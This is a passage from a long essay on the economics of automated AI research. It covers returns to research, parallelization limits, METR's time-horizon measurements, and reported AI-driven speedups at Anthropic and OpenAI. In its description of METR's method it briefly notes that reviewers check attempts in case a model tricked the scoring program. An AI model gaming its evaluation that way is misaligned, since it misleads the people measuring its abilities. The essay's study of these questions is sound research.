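| 0.7 | 5 times the speed | 126 times | 15,800 times |
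| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 8 times | 63 times |

The choice of λ makes a modest difference to the forecast when a research team grows tenfold, but it matters more than almost any other number when a company replaces a few thousand researchers with millions of AI copies.

These speeds also apply only at the start. Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 2.4, which are common values for the economy as a whole. With 1,000 times as many researchers, technology would at first grow 178 times as fast as before. Once the level of technology had doubled, the growth rate would fall to 34 times its old value, and after another doubling to about 6 times. The number of researchers would have to keep rising to maintain the initial growth rate.

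### What history shows

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws on a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. Technological progress didn't speed up over that time, so each researcher must have added less and less to the growth rate.

The record doesn't show how much of this decline came from crowding and how much from ideas getting harder to find. When technology grows steadily, the equation simplifies to:

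growth rate of technology = λ × growth rate of researchers ÷ β

Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1, assuming that λ was 1, which means no crowding. With λ at 0.75, their estimate of β fell to 2.4. Both pairs predict technology growth of 1.3% to 1.4% a year, so they fit the same history about equally well. The value of 0.75 that many forecasts use is therefore largely an assumption.

Other evidence narrows the range only a little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Jones and Williams that suggests λ is above 0.5. It also cites Ekerdt and Wu, who argued in 2024 that about half of the apparent crowding comes from a fall in average ability as the profession grows, because the most talented people tend to become researchers first. Copies of a model are all equally able, so λ would be closer to 1 for them.

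Even a precise estimate of the exponent for human researchers might not hold for AI. Bloom and colleagues' data come from a profession that grew by a few per cent a year and had time to found new laboratories and open new fields. Forecasters use the same exponent for an AI workforce that might grow a thousandfold in months.

### A limit on how many researchers can help

If λ is above zero, the equation allows progress of any speed, given enough researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several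 times over.

Trammell proposes adding "parallelization technology" to the equation, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory, which engineers could use to test many changes at once, and Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, but that automation could reverse this.

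A company can't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once, however many chips it has. Trammell points out that even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, more than anyone could store, let alone test. Researchers therefore have to learn from some experiments before choosing others, so the serial steps that limit teams of copies on a single project remain.

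A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which credits Trammell with the point, gives an idea of how much is at stake. It replaces L^0.75 with a logarithm, adjusted so that a small increase in researchers has the same effect as before. Multiplying the researchers by n then multiplies the speed by 1 + 0.75 × ln n:

| Increase in researchers | Speed-up with the usual equation | Speed-up with the logarithm |
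|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

The two formulas are hard to tell apart in a study of what happens when laboratories double their staff, but with ten million times as many researchers, their predictions differ by a factor of more than 13,000. Under the logarithmic formula, every added researcher still speeds up progress, so there is no strict limit. But MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that with this formula, their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, particularly if ideas also get harder to find.

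Trammell describes three possible outcomes once AI can do AI research:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual equation still gives the right answer.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, though less sharply.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may make AI progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

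He doesn't claim to know which is most likely. Copies should be much easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. He expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. After that, progress might depend on how quickly the copies find better ways to organise themselves.

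Copies also think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This counts against the conclusion from Ekerdt and Wu's work, since a workforce of uniformly high ability can still waste most of its effort on the same few ideas. Trammell expects developers to make copies more varied eventually, through further training and learning on the job.

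In July 2026, Trammell wrote that researchers had barely studied how well AI research can run in parallel. He proposed giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, run more efficiently. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents begin to duplicate work or spend too much effort on coordination. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much they could raise that limit.

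Any test would need careful design, because a large group might slow down either from crowding or because it had already found the easy improvements. Kim and colleagues' experiments on teams of agents leave this open, since their teams were small and none worked on a long research problem.

### How forecasters convert copies into progress

Without such measurements, forecasters rely on judgement. A post from 2025, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compares three imaginary AI companies. Each has the same total computation, equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year, but they have different amounts of time and different staff:

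| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | A normal mix | All among the world's best |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company where 200,000 AI copies do the research, working 50 times as fast as people. The author took these numbers from the forecast *AI 2027*, but reports getting similar ones independently. Part of the 50-fold speed comes from working 24 hours a day instead of eight.

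Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp does in its year. The author guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of a year to match SlowCorp's output. AutomatedCorp improves on NormalCorp's time and staff by a similar amount, so it should also progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and the author's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why today's companies happen to be near the point where more and faster researchers stop helping.

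The staff numbers rise only fivefold between the first two companies but 50-fold between the last two. To make the steps comparable, the author assumes that crowding gets worse as companies grow. This is roughly the same as using a λ of 0.7 for the smaller step and 0.3 for the larger one:

5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2

If λ stayed at 0.7, 50 times the staff would give a 15-fold gain instead of a 3.2-fold one. The author chose these exponents to allow generously for crowding and did not base them on measurements of AI research. The 20-fold speed-up is also a guess. Multiplying the gains from speed and numbers alone would give 50 × 3.2 = 160, so 20 leaves a lot of room for other limits, such as the fixed supply of computation.

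The post considers whether making researchers much faster might add little to progress, even if making them much slower would greatly reduce it, because faster researchers would soon run short of computation for their experiments. Similarly, a farmer with 100 times less water would harvest much less wheat, but one with 100 times more might gain very little. The author doubts that research works this way, because the computation used in AI research had grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, and researchers had kept finding uses for it.

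One commenter replied that the number of experiments run near the size of the best models may matter more, and that this number hadn't grown nearly as much because the best models had grown too. The author suggested that automated researchers could aim for a smaller model and run many experiments at that size. The commenter thought this might work, but doubted that researchers could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models as weak as GPT-2. Testing a method on a model too weak to benefit from it doesn't show whether the method would help a stronger one.

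MacAskill and Moorhouse instead compare growth rates. They estimate that each year the computation available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold, while the computation needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. The number of copies a company could run therefore grows 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, 600 times the roughly 4% annual growth in the number of human researchers.

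The comparison assumes that total AI research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this reasonable but accept that others may disagree. The comparison measures effort rather than discoveries, so they then allow for crowding, with a λ of 0.75, and for ideas getting harder to find. On those assumptions, a century of progress in ten years would take about 600 times today's research effort. In their conservative scenario, effort grows ten-million-fold over the decade, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace.

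However, much of the 25-fold growth depends on buying hardware. The tenfold fall in running costs comes partly from larger training runs, and the 2.5-fold growth in computation requires new chips and data centres. If AI had to improve on existing chips, the number of copies would grow only as fast as better software allowed.

### When better AI speeds up its own improvement

The research equation shows when software alone could keep progress accelerating. Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many copies, so L is proportional to A. Writing L = c·A and substituting it into the equation gives:

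dA/dt = δ·c^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1, or equivalently if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r. Each doubling of the total research done so far doubles efficiency r times. If r is above 1, each generation of copies more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding new ideas, but if r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

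Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy give an r of only about 0.3. If AI research were like that, automating it would produce a burst of progress that soon faded. Estimates for software are higher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects several of them, including estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Houlden, and by Erdil and colleagues:

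| Field | Study | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but all the ranges except one include values below it. Whether r is above 1 makes a large difference to how fast AI would improve. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and there were no other bottlenecks, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation.

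Researchers can estimate r without separating crowding from the growing difficulty of ideas, because r depends only on their ratio. Estimates of r are therefore more reliable than estimates of λ. But how much progress would jump when copies first replaced people depends on λ itself, so r isn't enough to predict it. The estimates of r also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips as well as researchers. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which a company with a fixed supply wouldn't have.

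### How strong the loop is now

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so its improvements feed back only partly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per point of ability) × (points of ability gained from better algorithms) > 1

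They put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from the relationship between computation and index scores that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The factor is 2.7 because the formula uses natural logarithms. Each point would therefore have to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

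Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the reported fourfold gain is very likely an exaggeration. An engineer's productivity is also only part of a company's research effort, which includes computation for experiments. For both reasons, the real figure was probably below 9%.

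An average over more than a year could still hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones, because an improvement that lets AI take over whole projects helps research more than one that lets it finish a line of code. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### What could weaken the loop

Cunningham and colleagues' condition can hold for a while and then fail. If people remain better at choosing experiments, extra copies that only write code will eventually have to wait for someone to choose the next experiment. Computation could also run short, because testing every new idea about training requires the same chips.

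The evidence on computation is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments have often predicted the results of much larger ones, as scaling laws show, but some methods may work only in large models.

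Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that gives reason to worry about the latter. They accounted for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on model size contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else only about 2.6. If this is typical, clever copies with a fixed number of chips might soon run out of improvements that work at the model sizes those chips can support.

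A shortage of human data could hold back AI progress by breaking the loop at a different point. Copies might find better algorithms that barely raise ability because the next model has nothing new to learn from. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the points gained from better algorithms would then fall towards zero, and even unlimited copies could not make up for it.

Whether it would happen depends on how much past progress came from better data, which is unsettled. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study which concludes that most algorithmic progress lets models learn as much from less data, and an essay in which Beren Millidge argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress was improvement in the data. If Millidge is right, copies could still help by building better practice tasks, but automating the search for algorithms would achieve less than the historical trend suggests.

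A shortage might also do less harm in AI research than in fields with slower feedback, because copies can test their changes quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI's ability to improve algorithms might accelerate even if its ability at most other work does not. An average score for "ability" would hide this difference.

Progress can also come in spurts, even when the AI copies work as hard as ever. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and the copies make one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 1 to 0.505, so training becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on the cheaper process would barely reduce the total.

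Better AI earns more revenue, which could relieve some of these shortages by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can strengthen the software loop, or even sustain acceleration without it. The economic loop is slower, though, because companies have to build data centres and collect the data.

### Cheaper copies or more capable ones

The research equation treats two poor researchers as a substitute for one good one. Tadepalli objects that, taken literally, this means some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an example from chess. In 1999, Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four strong players suggested.

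Tadepalli's model replaces the single quantity L with a long list of research tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. AI can improve by becoming more capable, which lets it do more of the tasks, or by becoming more efficient, which lets the same chips do more work on tasks it can already do. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

Efficiency alone isn't enough, because the human tasks eventually hold everything up. Tadepalli derives the most that research effort could grow if AI could do a share α of the tasks and had unlimited computation:

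(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is zero, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, taken from economic models of automation.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that effort can grow if σ = 0 | Most that effort can grow if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
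| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

When σ is zero, the limits are the same as under Amdahl's law with unlimited copies, but at 0.61 they are so much higher that a few remaining human tasks would hardly matter for a long time. Published estimates of σ cover nearly this whole range, so nobody can say with confidence how much a company would gain by automating 90% of its research.

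Greater capability alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating either. If AI learns to do more tasks but still takes as much compute to run, the same chips have to cover more work. The company can use AI for more kinds of work but can't run more copies at once, and ideas keep getting harder to find. Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough, and faster improvement in one can't compensate for slow improvement in the other.

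Tadepalli estimates the two rates separately. He compares efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year with research staff growth of about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1.

For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. He calculates that each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the work in METR's tests that only people could do before. After excluding the part of the trend that came from more computation, he gets returns of 3.45. The calculation assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, so an AI that can complete week-long programming projects could also do every shorter research task. That seems doubtful for tasks such as judging which idea is worth a month of computation.

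Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from the published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. He warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges reflect disagreement between studies rather than a known distribution. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, and uncertainty about it mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. The efficiency estimates he uses range from 9% to more than threefold a year.

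In this model, the number of copies is more likely to limit progress than what each copy can do, which is almost the reverse of the human-pace argument. But the model leaves out several things that could change this result. It doesn't treat data or the computation used for experiments as separate inputs, so it can't test whether a shortage of either would slow progress. It also counts AI becoming better than any human at a task only as a gain in efficiency, so it excludes progress that comes from exceptional judgement about what to research.

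### What AI researchers see as the limits

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would automate AI research and what might hinder it. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

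Interviewees mentioned possible constraints in 16 interviews, including computation in 11 and data in five. Some researchers who mentioned computation saw it as an engineering problem that more hardware would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. One researcher at a leading company saw no limit except perhaps data, which they thought would determine how far self-improvement could go. Another saw human time as a limit, but expected it to disappear once models could judge their own answers well enough.

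Fifteen researchers distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce many ideas. If those two are right, extra copies would add less to research than you would expect from their number, as happens with maths problems whose answers can't be checked automatically.

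The counts show which limits researchers mentioned in conversation, so a researcher who didn't mention data may still consider it important. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to take part weren't a random sample. One author did the main sorting of answers into themes, and no second person checked it. The interviews took place before companies began to report that AI wrote most of their code, and some interviewees may since have changed their minds about what limits research.

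## The observed pace of frontier models and their developers

If human-paced data held single models to a human pace of improvement, the limit should be visible in the record of the best models. METR's measurements now cover the period from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to late 2026. AI companies have also begun to publish detailed figures on how much research their agents do, so we can compare growth in the copies' work with growth in the next models' ability.

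### How METR measures a time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used this to define the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* goes roughly like this:

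1. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. A model with suitable tools makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program scores them.
3. Reviewers check suspicious attempts, in case the model tricked the scoring program.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.

The curve can be written as:

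p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete 80% of three-hour tasks and 99% of seven-minute tasks. Requiring higher reliability therefore shortens the horizon a great deal.

### From minutes to hours

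In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its series with 228 tasks instead of 170. Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few days later, and Cotra (2026) gives its figure in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
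| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The horizon grew about 200-fold in 35 months, doubling roughly every four and a half months. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone allows a doubling time from three and a half to nearly five and a half months.

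Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. She doesn't take that figure literally, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too cautious.

METR's estimate of the trend depends on where it starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
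| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Two more years of growth from a 12-hour horizon would bring it to about one working month at the slowest of these rates and nearly two working years at the fastest. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024, so even estimates based on the same test suite differ depending on the models and dates included.

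The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the older set of tasks and 131 days with the newer one. The newer tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the newer tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had overstated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table predate this correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate, so the mistake didn't change the overall picture.

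A bigger problem is that the test is now almost too easy to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The rest are estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The same proportional increase in the time horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the progress after GPT-4 came from crossing this range. It doesn't explain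 the recent speed, however, because the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours in the year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, entirely above the range.

### A second measure

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also shows fast progress. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch estimates that the best score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

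The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb for converting these points into time horizons. Among the models that METR has measured, five points went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year:

14 ÷ 5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days

This is almost exactly METR's figure for the period since 2023. The conversion depends on METR's results, so the match isn't an independent check, but it suggests that METR's choice of tasks isn't the only reason progress looks fast.

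Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well possible trends on four measures predicted data not used to fit them. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The faster pace may not last if Ord is right that developers can't keep increasing RL as steeply as they did for those models.

### Reading a 12-hour horizon

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task. It doesn't mean that a model works for 12 hours or has 200 times GPT-4's intellect. METR says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 one-hour problems wouldn't give a model a 1,000-hour horizon, because many copies could share those problems. METR wants connected work, such as fixing a complex program where each repair reveals a new fault. The horizon measures one model's ability and is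 a poor guide to total output.

The 12 hours is also how long the work would take someone new to the project. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know nothing about the particular project beforehand. Someone who knew it well could be as much as ten times faster, according to an estimate Naam cites, which would reduce the 12 hours to a little over one.

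On tasks that took people between an hour and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance on each one. Running more copies would mainly have helped on the tasks with mixed results.

Nearly all of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

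Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the models were still weaker at judgement than at coding.

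That split fits the explanation that fast progress on long tasks came partly from quick scoring. It also matters for what parallel copies can do, since someone has to decide which of their results are worth using.

### The pace against human yardsticks

Against one person's learning, the record is clearly fast. In just under three years, the best models went from tasks that take METR's contractors a few minutes to tasks that take them about 12 hours. Someone who started learning to program when GPT-4 came out would still have had less experience than the average contractor. (The models' head start from the written record still makes the comparison a little unfair.)

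Over the same 35 months, the length of tasks models can do grew quickly, while the people METR measures them against stayed much the same. At the 4.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues estimated, human research effort would have grown by only about 13% in that time. Dividing one growth rate by the other would produce a meaningless number, because a longer time horizon isn't the same as more research effort.

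METR's series provides hardly any evidence of how models compare with what humanity knows. Its tasks have clear goals and tests, so a model can do well on them without discovering anything new. Results such as new mathematical proofs are better evidence of models going beyond existing knowledge, but nobody has combined them into a trend to compare with the growth of human knowledge.

So the third premise of the human-pace argument fails as a limit on speed for well-specified software work. It could still be right as a ceiling that models haven't reached.

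### Computation, data and the limits of the record

Developers increased several inputs while the horizon was growing. The table applies the trends given earlier to the 35 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. The two models' developers haven't published enough to compare their training directly.

| | Growth in a year | Growth over 35 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 6.2-fold | 206-fold |
| Training computation | 4-fold | 57-fold |
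| Training data, had the trend up to 2024 continued | 2.4-fold | 13-fold |
| Text on the indexed web | 5% | 15% |

The figure for training data is probably too high, since training sets seem to have fallen behind their old trend. The horizon still grew quickly, but developers could draw on existing text during that time, so the record is not evidence of what would happen if the human pace of new data tightly limited pre-training.

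Staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency also grew. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and that the computation needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computation went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Because so many inputs grew at once, it is hard to attribute the rise in ability to any one of them.

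Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if computation were the real driver. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that experiments requiring computation are what improve algorithms. In growth rates:

growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training computation + growth of efficiency)

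growth of efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experimental computation

γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective computation rises by 1%, and λ and β have the same meaning as in the economics of research. If both kinds of computation grow at rate g, the horizon grows at γ(1 + λ/β) × g. Halving the growth of computation would then halve the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's projections, in which growth in computation slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than on the simple trend.

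Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not in training method. Horizons rose with computation roughly as the theory requires, though the line flattened for the largest models. The likely reason is that Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no more data. When they adjusted for this with the Chinchilla formula, the fit improved.

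The flattening is what we would expect from a shortage of data, but it is based on very few models, and the adjustment doesn't prove the cause. The forecast also leaves out research labour, both human and AI, so it excludes by assumption the possibility that many AI copies could speed up research on a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable.

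Smooth growth so far also says little about where it will stop. METR notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can imply wildly different ceilings. On such a curve:

growth rate = g × (1 − H/K)

H is the current horizon, K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate with no ceiling. If the ceiling were 120 hours, growth at a horizon of 12 hours would be only 10% slower than with no ceiling. The doubling time would be about 146 days instead of 131, and the interval around Opus 4.6 is wide enough to easily hide that difference. A limit from human data or slow feedback could therefore be fairly close without yet being visible in the measurements.

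### What agents have added at Anthropic

By 2026, AI companies had large numbers of copies doing real research, the sort of experiment that the economics of research lacked. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at a time on one of its internal platforms, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, however, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. But Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

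*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

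METR then published a fuller study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data about models, computation and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

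Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true factor might be from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI. Most of this contribution came from AI assisting human researchers rather than working fully on its own.

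If METR is right, the work of many copies has already made single models improve faster, at least on tasks that are easy to check. That speedup would also be evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that computation alone drives progress, unless the computation used for experiments grew unusually fast.

However, Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. The economists and METR could both be partly right, since a company can hire more people and run more experiments without training larger models any faster.

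The starting point may also exaggerate the acceleration, because METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. The acceleration is harder to see in released models alone.

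METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether a data shortage is holding back a leading company, but METR had little confidence in the conclusion, having changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

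Anthropic's employees reported a far bigger effect on their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

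Even if the doubling were real, it wouldn't settle whether AI progress can now sustain its own acceleration. Under Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, research effort has to rise about 15% for each point gained on the Capabilities Index, so a doubling would be enough only if the two models were less than about five points apart.

### What agents have added at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more detail about the work itself. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, it estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own:

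| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

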